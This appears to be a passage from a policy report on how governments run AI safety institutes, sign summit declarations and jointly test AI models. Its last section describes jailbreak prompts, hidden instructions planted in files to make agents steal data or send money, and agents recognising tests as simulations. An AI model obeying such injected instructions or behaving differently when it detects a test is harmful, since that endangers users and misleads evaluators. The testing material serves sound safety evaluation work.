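Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that the "Safety" in AISI's name would become "Security". The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its early priorities already included dangerous capabilities and system security, so the change mainly added work on crime and removed work on discrimination. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) quotes the government's announcement that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

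AISI still has an international duty, but it is vaguer than before. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving "governments", in the plural, a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and it commits to sharing findings with "allies". In 2023 the British government had promised to share test results with other countries where the models would be used, a much larger group. A line on a website is weak evidence of a policy change, though, and AISI's mandate has no equivalent of CAISI's instruction to resist foreign regulation.

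The AI Security Institute (AISI) needs foreign companies' cooperation even for its domestic work. It has access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and a research agreement with Google DeepMind. It advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits, and its technical staff include former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) describes the worry that such close ties could compromise a safety body's independence.

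Sources disagree about which department now hosts AISI. In October 2026 its website still placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham had broken up in July. The UK government's official account of the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes*, places AISI in the Cabinet Office, as does Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*. Some accounts instead name the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, probably because it also houses the Cabinet Office's core functions.

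The move brings AISI closer to the prime minister, which may help its warnings be heard. It also puts AISI in the department responsible for getting the civil service to use more AI. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is charged with using AI to benefit growth and public services. The UK government announced no change to AISI's tasks, but the officials its staff most need to convince may now also be in charge of promoting the technology.

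### The European mandate

The EU AI Office works under the AI Act, so the Commission can't change the office's powers without the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The Act's purpose is to improve the EU's single market and promote trustworthy AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. This purpose is also domestic, because it concerns the Union's own market and people.

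The Office can ask a developer for documents. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and the Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The Act set August 2026 for these enforcement powers to start. They apply to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the most capable models mostly come from American companies.

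The Network therefore has one member, in Brussels, that regulates American AI and another, in Washington, whose mandate is to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of it. The two can still agree on how to measure a model's skill at cyberattacks. They are much less likely to agree on what should follow from a high score, because the Brussels body could issue an order where its Washington counterpart could start a voluntary discussion with the developer.

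The European mandate is the only one of the three with any real connection to labour standards. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bans forced labour and guarantees fair working conditions, and the AI Act treats software for hiring or managing workers as high-risk. These rules protect people inside the Union who are affected by AI systems, but they don't set pay or safety rules for someone in Nairobi who labels training data for a model sold in Paris. The Act also excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Office has no role in applying humanitarian law to weapons.

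### Other governments' choices

Elsewhere, a body's location says a good deal about what its government wanted from it.

**Japan** put its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry, and about a dozen ministries and agencies are involved. The institute's 2024 guide to evaluating AI safety includes checks for fairness and inclusion, the kind of work that the UK's AISI gave up a few months later.

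**South Korea** opened its institute in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research centre. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis and includes international cooperation among its tasks. A minister would therefore find it harder to end that cooperation than Lutnick found it to change CAISI's aims.

Singapore made an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. Canada placed its institute in the industry ministry, with C$50 million over five years. Government scientists do part of the Canadian research, and academics do the rest with grants. Neither institute regulates companies.

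**France** took a more security-minded approach. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry together steer its institute, which was founded in January 2025. The institute coordinates existing organisations, including the national cybersecurity agency and a computer science institute, and is not a separate legal entity.

**India** announced a network of universities and other partners under the electronics ministry's IndiaAI Mission. The network emphasises research on Indian data and the country's many languages. Iyer had predicted that institutes in developing countries might prioritise innovation and the benefits of AI as well as safety.

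**Australia** announced an institute in its industry department in late 2025 and has since added a separate Office of AI. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, the office will draw up and legislate a national AI standard, with compulsory energy and water requirements for large data centres and strong copyright protection. A testing institute would be unlikely to take up these domestic concerns.

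Kenya joined the Network in 2024 without a dedicated institute, so ministry officials represented it. A country in that position can take part in discussions about tests, but it has few staff to run them and must rely heavily on what other members choose to share.

**China's** nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It links universities, laboratories and state-backed institutes, and presents itself as China's counterpart to safety institutes abroad. It gives China a body to put forward in international talks, but it is not a single government testing office like AISI. China is not a member of the Network.

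### Retreat or narrowing

Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, sees the changes of 2025 as a retreat. In her account, governments first promised to work with one another, with academics and with civil society, but ended up studying only dangers to the state. They kept child abuse images on the agenda but dropped discrimination, even though researchers had documented it for years. She concluded from CAISI's instructions on foreign regulation and standards that CAISI wanted to control other countries' choices more than to collaborate with them.

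The argument that the mandates were narrowed starts with what the bodies kept. Chris MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the change continued the institute's "core mission under a new name" and reflected bipartisan support.

ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick as wanting somewhere people could ask "Is this a safe model?" without the government regulating it. On this view, a body that works on cyberattacks and biological weapons can keep its funding through a change of government, and its allies benefit because those dangers cross borders.

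CAISI's funding only partly supports this argument. Its budget stayed flat in the first fiscal year after the renaming, so the narrower mandate did not immediately bring in more money. The later budget request and the 29–0 committee vote are better evidence, though concern about more capable models may explain them just as well. Obernolte argued for more money by citing OpenAI's disclosure that week of a cyberattack by one of its models.

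Bias was already losing priority under the Biden administration, which also complicates the idea of a retreat in 2025. Oduro recalls that NIST proposed a working group on society and technology while setting up the American institute in November 2023, and later turned it into a group on safety and security. She also accepts that the earlier institute partly served American dominance.

Narrowing seems the better description of the change at AISI, which gave up one area of research, took on another, and still has a mission to inform other governments. It also fits CAISI's testing work. But CAISI's instructions on foreign regulation and standards add a job in trade diplomacy and replace a goal of coordination with one of national advantage, so Oduro's reading is stronger there.

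Part of the disagreement is about what the original shared aims were. People who think AI safety always meant preventing catastrophes will see little loss in no longer working on bias, while those who took the early promises of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI to include fair treatment will see the narrower focus as a retreat, even if the governments share every test result.

### Mandates and conduct

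A mandate is good evidence of what a government will defend in public and fund, but much poorer evidence of how staff spend their time. For example, a mandate to seek dominance did not prevent CAISI from carrying out joint work with AISI after both bodies were renamed in 2025. Nor did it prevent NIST from publicising a list of key testing practices from the Network after the Network took its present name.

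The work of Britain's AISI has been broader than its mandate in at least one respect. AISI ran large experiments on how conversational AI changes people's political opinions and published the results in *Science* in December 2025. Political persuasion can be a security problem if a hostile state uses it, but the study also concerns the effects on society that seemed to lose priority in the move to "Security".

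A body can also do less than its mandate allows, particularly when someone else makes the decision. The White House's September 2026 request to withhold models from AISI could not have been predicted from CAISI's six tasks. To judge whether cooperation will last, foreign partners therefore need to watch the White House as well as CAISI.

The American and British mandates don't mention labour standards, so nobody at CAISI or AISI has a stated duty to ask who labelled a model's training data, or on what terms. A tester who wanted to raise the question would have to justify it as a matter of security, for instance by arguing that badly treated workers produce unreliable safety data. The omission doesn't show that either government opposes labour standards, since other ministries deal with labour and may be doing so abroad.

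## What governments have signed, refused and carried out

Unlike mandates, which instruct a government's own officials, signatures, votes and ratifications are addressed to other governments, which can compare them with what happens next. Since November 2023, four AI summits have ended in declarations, governments have voted on AI at the United Nations and signed a treaty, and the EU has postponed part of its own AI law.

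### Four summit declarations

The EU signed all four declarations. The table counts only countries.

| Summit | Countries | US | UK | China | On workers | On poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Employment, as one area where AI is in use | Help with building AI capacity |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 | Yes | Yes | No | Retraining; employees' rights and safety | Joint research and training |
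| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | No | No | Yes | A network to study jobs and working conditions | Closing digital divides |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Voluntary principles on retraining | Affordable access to AI |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from frontier models and to each write their own policies in response, "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances". That clause allowed China, Saudi Arabia and the United States to all sign without agreeing on any rules.

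Ministers went further in Seoul by accepting a role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models developed in their own countries, according to their statement in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). They said a model could be severely dangerous if it could help someone build chemical or biological weapons or could evade human oversight. They also planned to work out thresholds for severe risk, with the "ambition" of having proposals ready before the Paris summit. China attended the session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

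The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its list of signatories, covered access to AI, energy use, market concentration and jobs. It is the only one of the four texts to mention working conditions. Its signatories also wanted a "global reflection" on AI that included humanitarian law, although a note in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) limits the statement to civil uses.

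At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, governments mostly "took note" of initiatives. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists a voluntary charter on access to AI, a voluntary network of scientific institutions and voluntary principles for retraining workers. It does not contain the words "safety" or "human rights". *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

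The number of signatories roughly tripled between Seoul and New Delhi, while the promises about safety became vaguer. This fits the argument of Downs and his co-authors that governments prefer promises they can easily keep. But longer guest lists explain some of the growth in signatories. Britain limited its summit to 100 people representing 30 countries, while France had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

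All four texts offer poorer countries something, usually help with skills or access to technology, but none specifies a sum of money. Where they mention workers, they mean people whose jobs AI may change, and none mentions the data workers who help make the models.

### The refusals in Paris

The British and American governments refused to sign the Paris statement for what the Law Gazette called "apparently contrary" reasons. Britain suggested that the text did too little. The United States declined to explain its decision, but its vice president, JD Vance, argued in a speech at the summit that governments were already doing too much.

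The British government agreed with much of the statement but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to a spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Five months later, a minister, Twycross (2025), gave a member of the House of Lords the same two reasons for not signing, in almost the same words, and added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

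Few observers found this satisfying. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI policy research group, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal risked undercutting Britain's credibility on AI safety. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

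That last comment suggests another possible motive. President Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, and Britain was trying to stay on good terms with Washington. Downing Street denied any connection, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". According to Reuters, a spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, also said that Britain would "only ever sign up to" initiatives that served that interest. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a government might well see good relations with the United States as in the national interest.

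A year after Paris, Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less on global governance and nothing specific on national security. This suggests that those gaps alone did not keep it from signing the Paris text. The obvious difference is that the United States signed in New Delhi. However, Britain did not follow Washington on everything, since it did not join the American vote against a UN scientific panel that same month. Most likely, Britain's objections to the Paris text were real but minor, and the disadvantages of signing it without the United States seemed to outweigh the benefits.

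Vance's speech is the best evidence of American motives. He told the summit that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), from the law firm Mintz, lists the speech's four priorities: making American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias, and finding a "pro-worker growth path". Vance also criticised two EU laws, on online content and on data protection, for the burdens they put on American companies. DW reported his warning that countries that bought cheap technology from authoritarian states were "chaining" themselves to a master.

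CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. They probably didn't object to the wording on jobs, since Vance's fourth priority was pro-worker AI growth.

The New Delhi declaration dropped most of what the Americans reportedly disliked in the Paris text. It does not mention diversity or the UN, it includes the phrase "respecting national sovereignty", and it treats energy mainly as a matter of efficiency. All the G7 countries endorsed it, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). The American refusal in Paris may therefore have weakened the next text. But India had its own reasons for writing about access and growth, and it also wanted better relations with Washington. During the summit it joined Pax Silica,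 an American-led alliance on chip supply chains, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

Four other countries that had signed at Bletchley are missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Their absence attracted much less attention. A country can apparently leave a declaration unsigned with almost no consequence if nobody expected it to lead.

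### Which promises governments carried out

The clearest success from Bletchley is the *International AI Safety Report*. Leaders at the summit asked for a shared body of evidence on general-purpose AI, and two full editions have since appeared. Bengio and colleagues list the countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, which include China and every other country that signed at Bletchley except the United States.

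Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds and only notes the "voluntary commitments launched" at earlier summits. This did not break a commitment, because the ministers had only stated an ambition. Companies did better. CSIS found that many of the leading developers that made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul had met them by the Paris summit. Twelve companies published or updated documents on managing frontier risks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues.

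A wider group of countries shows a similar pattern. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the China-based World Internet Conference, used public information to assess how prepared 24 countries were for risks from frontier AI, based on 22 indicators ranging from laws to incident reporting. Most countries did relatively well on setting up institutions, which is one of the easier commitments to keep, and worse on testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

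Qiao and colleagues measured readiness, though, and a country can be ready without having kept any particular promise. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto measures compliance more directly. Its analysts select commitments from each G7 summit and check what each member has done about them before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The group converts an average score s into a percentage using (s + 1)/2. Suppose that, on one AI commitment, five of the eight members (the seven countries and the EU) get +1, two get 0 and one gets −1. The average is 4/8, or 0.5, which becomes 75%.

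On this scale, a member that has only made a start gets 0, which looks better once converted to 50%. Publishing guidance that officials were already writing, the kind of shallow compliance Downs and his co-authors warned about, can earn the same +1 as passing a difficult law. Each score also covers about a year, so an American score earned under President Biden would be a poor guide to American conduct now.

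Compliance scores also leave out promises that leaders stop making, so no member can lose a point for dropping one. The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023, produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and G7 countries updated its reporting framework in May 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leaders didn't mention the process in their texts at the Évian summit a month later.

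### The United Nations panel and its rivals

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report on AI every year, and a Global Dialogue in which all member states could discuss AI governance. Creating them fulfilled a commitment that signatories of the Paris statement had made.

The Assembly adopted the AI resolution by consensus, which the EU's speaker welcomed. American support was probably weak even then, but the United States let the resolution pass. It was evidently willing to oppose a text alone that day. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, it demanded a vote at the same meeting on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it.

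On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of its scientific panel on artificial intelligence. The United States, which had again asked for a recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated.

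The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The delegate argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

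The objection is wrong if taken literally, because the panel can't regulate anything. It reviews existing research, and when it presented its first report in July, its co-chairs declined to recommend any policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. The objection makes more sense as a worry that a scientific body recognised by every country could later give other governments a basis for rules. Those rules would fall mostly on American companies because, by the panel's own figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

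A week after the vote, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The two decisions are consistent if Washington objects to permanent institutions it doesn't control, rather than to international statements in general.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, and more than 60 ministers attended. Despite its vote, the United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

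In their summary of the meeting, the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. These included two points that no government is likely to dispute: that AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity as well as gain access, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit.

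The consultations before the Dialogue drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues also summarised a private discussion of the summer's meetings, in which several participants described Geneva as a first real opportunity for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found the talks abstract. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but so far has no mandate to continue after that.

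China has backed the UN's bodies and started building one of its own. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai. China presents it as a way to help countries build their own AI, not as an exclusive club. Participants in the discussion noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and said the organization was more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

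The United States also has its own group, Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories, including the EU, by the end of June 2026. By then, the United States and 34 other countries had also signed a joint statement in favour of a "pro-growth approach" to AI. Pax Silica's founding declaration is not binding either, but the State Department plans to support it with three funding agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. Some participants doubted that this was enough for the initiative's ambitions, and several questioned what the initiative had to offer without a public plan.

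Most governments take part in more than one of these forums. Kazakhstan, for example, signed the Paris and New Delhi declarations and joined Pax Silica. As long as none of these commitments requires much, a government has little reason to turn any of them down.

### The Council of Europe's convention

A country that ratifies the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must make sure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must assess and reduce the risks of AI systems and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. It must also give people whose rights a system has seriously affected enough information to challenge the decision and somewhere to complain.

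The duty is looser for other private companies. Each party must address the risks from these companies' AI, but it can either apply the convention's rules to them or take "other appropriate measures". Most frontier models come from private companies, so this choice affects how much of frontier AI development the rules cover. The convention has no rules on pay or working hours, and it exempts national security activities.

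The United States, Britain, the EU, Israel and Norway were among those that signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the first day, in September 2024. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in the first half of 2025. China has not signed. The convention needs five ratifications to come into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it was still not in force a year after the first signatures.

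Under the general law of treaties, a country that has signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose while deciding whether to ratify. That is a light duty compared with changing domestic law, which may explain why Britain's Labour government signed this treaty but refused, five months later, to sign a Paris statement with no legal force. Signing the treaty put off the hard decision about ratifying, whereas signing in Paris would have meant immediately taking a public position different from Washington's.

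The Biden administration signed the treaty. Senate approval would take 67 votes, and the current administration, which considers a UN research panel an overreach, seems unlikely to ask for them. It isn't obliged to withdraw the signature either, and a treaty can remain signed but unratified for decades.

### The delay of the EU AI Act

The EU has gone further than any other signatory of the summit declarations by turning general promises about safe AI into a law with fines, the AI Act. In 2026 it used a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus to postpone the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay covers the rules on software for hiring and managing workers, the part of the Act that affects labour most directly.

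The European Commission insisted in July 2025 that there would be no pause in the AI Act, but in November it proposed one. American pressure is one possible cause. In August President Trump had threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. A few days after the Commission's proposal, Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. The Commission denied that it was acting under American pressure.

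There are good reasons to doubt that the threats were the main cause of the delay, despite the suspicious timing. European companies also wanted it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's plans, called for a pause on the high-risk rules.

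The technical standards were also late. Companies were supposed to use them to show that their high-risk systems complied with the Act, but the European standards bodies approved the first one only in the summer of 2026, according to participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised. With so few standards ready, the Commission might have hesitated to enforce the rules in August even if it had heard nothing from Washington.

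The scope of the 16-month delay also suggests that the Commission was not mainly trying to satisfy Washington. The delay applied to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which European manufacturers, banks and employers also build and use. It did not cover the rules for general-purpose models, the part of the Act that burdens American frontier developers most. Nor did it cover the EU laws that American officials complained about most, which govern online platforms, digital markets and data protection.

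The threats may still have had a small effect. In Putnam's account of the 1978 Bonn summit, foreign demands helped a domestic minority get the policy it already wanted, and that seems to fit this case quite well. Officials who wanted lighter rules could cite the trade dispute as one more reason for them, and opponents of the delay had to consider what a refusal might cost European exporters. Outsiders probably can't know how much each consideration weighed, since everyone involved had a reason to describe the decision as their own.

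### How much each act reveals

An act is good evidence of commitment if an uncommitted government would be unlikely to do it. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer sees a 50% chance that a government is committed to cooperating on AI safety. If 95% of committed governments and 90% of uncommitted ones would sign a text like New Delhi's, a signature raises that probability to only about 51%. If 40% of committed governments but only 5% of uncommitted ones would ratify a demanding treaty, ratification would raise it from 50% to about 89%.

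With the same numbers, refusing the easy text would lower the probability to 33%. When nearly everyone signs, a refusal is much more informative than a signature. But this assumes that governments refuse a text because they find it too demanding. Britain said the Paris statement was not demanding enough, and an observer who believed that would raise the estimate instead. The calculation works better for the American vote at the UN, where the delegate objected broadly and almost no other country agreed.

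The consequences of signing or refusing also differ between countries. The United States is used to voting alone at the UN, and doing so doesn't stop it from sending an adviser to Geneva a few months later. Britain had more of its reputation at stake in Paris because it had hosted the first AI summit. A country with no frontier developers gives up nothing by promising to promote outside testing of its own frontier models.

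The actions that demanded more of governments were mostly unglamorous. Britain pays AISI staff to help produce a safety report that every government can read. The EU let the AI Act's transparency rules take effect on schedule in August 2026, even though the US government was openly hostile to its digital laws and European companies were asking for relief. The EU did postpone the high-risk rules, but keeping the transparency rules on schedule still demanded more of it than anything it signed in New Delhi.

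## Joint tests of AI models by several countries

Members of the Network have published three joint tests since November 2024, and these are the closest thing there is to experiments in cooperation on AI safety. A joint test takes far more work than signing a declaration. It occupies a safety body's staff for weeks, and the published results show which countries did the work.

### The Network and its change of name

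The United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 and became its first chair. The ten original members, all of which still belong, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) set four priorities: research, testing, guidance on matters such as how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries "at all levels of development". Most of its promises were qualified. Members would work together "in line with our mandates" and might share results from their domestic tests "as appropriate", so a member could withhold a dangerous finding without breaching the statement.

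Governments and charities also pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. The US government's share, $3.8 million, was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration closed the following year. In the same fact sheet, the US government announced a purely American taskforce, in which its safety institute would test models for biological, nuclear and cyber risks with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others. So the United States seems to have planned from the start to do its most sensitive testing at home and to work with its partners on methods.

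In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected the group's "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". The government also said that better measurement would build public trust, which it called vital to the adoption of AI. Britain became the Network's coordinator and was to help shape the joint work, but the announcement gave no reason for the choice.

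Serena Oduro had described the changes to the American and British bodies in 2025 as a retreat from broader promises. Critics of those changes could see the same pattern in the Network's decision to drop "safety" from its name, which came only after both bodies had done so. They could argue that the other members accepted Washington's priorities to keep the United States in the group. The American account of the Network two months later lends this some support. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

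However, the Australian, Canadian and Singaporean institutes still have "safety" in their names. The Network had also worked mostly on measurement from the beginning. Its first joint test, run under the old name, included school mathematics.

### The three exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bodies** | US, UK, Singapore | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK | The same nine |
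| **Models tested** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Two for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking, all unnamed |
| **Languages** | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |
| **Tasks** | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Up to 699 prompts per language on crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks | 156 tasks per language on fraud and data leaks; 119 hacking tasks |
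| **Main result** | Scores for the same model differed by up to 9.4 points | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable | 46% and 23% of fraud and leak tasks passed |

The first exercise was a rehearsal. Staff from the three bodies met weekly in October and November 2024 and ran public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, on a Meta model that anyone could download. They knew two of the benchmarks were too easy to distinguish between good models, but used them to learn about the process.

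On the mathematics benchmark, all three bodies gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that Singapore still measured 89.9% at first, while the UK measured 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and records of the model's answers, and traced the gap to the limit on answer length and the code that extracted the final answer from the text. If a limit cuts the model off before it states its answer, the model fails a question that it may have solved. With these settings aligned, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

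The gap on the reading test was larger, and this time it was deliberate. The test's F1 score combines precision P, the share of the words in the model's answer that are in the correct answer, with recall R, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If the correct answer is two words long and the model gives those two words plus two extra ones, P is 0.5, R is 1 and F1 is 0.67. An instruction to answer briefly can therefore raise the score without any change in the model's knowledge.

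The American team spent extra time writing detailed instructions and got a score of 82.7. Singapore and Britain gave basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. If results on a test of cyberattack skills varied as much, and governments had agreed to act on any model scoring above 80, only the American result would trigger action, and each government could defend its own result.

The second exercise tested how models responded to harmful requests in ten languages, and the United States did not take part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the participating bodies translated over 6,000 prompts, some of them jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran the models on these prompts. Another AI model then judged whether each answer was relevant and avoided enabling harm, and each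 body had people check those judgments in one to three languages.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, with results within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Jailbreaks were the main weakness. At least one of the two models gave acceptable answers only about half the time when the jailbreak was in Japanese, Korean or Kiswahili. Surprisingly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

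The AI judge's verdicts differed from the human checkers' on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, the judge had accepted an answer that gave harmful information after a warning. In one case, someone asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would need, and the judge accepted the answer. A country that relied on the AI judge alone would probably overestimate how safe the models were in its language.

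Some prompts did not work as intended in other countries. Canada's institute, which checked the Cantonese answers, found that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright violation, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada.

These results come from a single run in each language, although repeated trials in English and Japanese gave fairly consistent answers. Many languages also had few human checkers. The differences between languages ranked next to each other are therefore less reliable than the finding of a general weakness against jailbreaks.

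### Testing agents

In July 2025 the same nine bodies moved on to testing AI agents, which use tools and take several steps on their own. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part led by Singapore, in which agents had simulated tools such as email and bank accounts. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction to steal data or send money. A third kind was harmless but vague, such as sending private information to someone who shared a name with several other contacts.

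One agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. These results are worse than those of the second exercise, partly because of how a pass was defined. On the vague tasks, an agent also failed if it refused to help or could not operate the tools, and about 30% of harmless tasks in English failed because the agent did not execute them properly. An incompetent agent could thus get a low safety score without harming anyone. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how such an agent would behave once it became more capable.

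Translation was harder too, because the teams had to translate parts of the tools' code as well as the prompts. If a name changed in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail. Some agents also identified the test as a simulation. One invented personal details for a fake social security application, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It might have refused if it had treated the application as real.

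The UK led a separate part on hacking, in which AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two models on 119 practice tasks. They changed one setting at a time, including the randomness of the model's answers, its tools and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it could use. Most changes made little difference. One model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the attempts it failed on the harder benchmark, but doubling the limit to 5 million barely improved its results because it mostly used the extra tokens unproductively.

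The number of attempts mattered more. On the easier benchmark, one model solved 57% of the tasks on some attempts but not on others. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its average score on the task is 30%, but its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. Two governments could correctly report 30% and 97% for the same model if one used the average score and the other used the chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

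In the full report on the exercise, higher randomness hurt the model labelled E and did not affect model F, but UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reverses the two. The error is probably in the summary, since the full report includes a detailed analysis. The models' real names are hidden, so readers cannot easily check by running the test themselves.

### What the members standardised

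The Network appears not to have published another joint exercise since July 2025, and has concentrated on writing down what its members learned. In February 2026 it listed eight areas of agreement, including that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, make their tests repeatable in principle and consider different languages and cultures. Members left open what information to share, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

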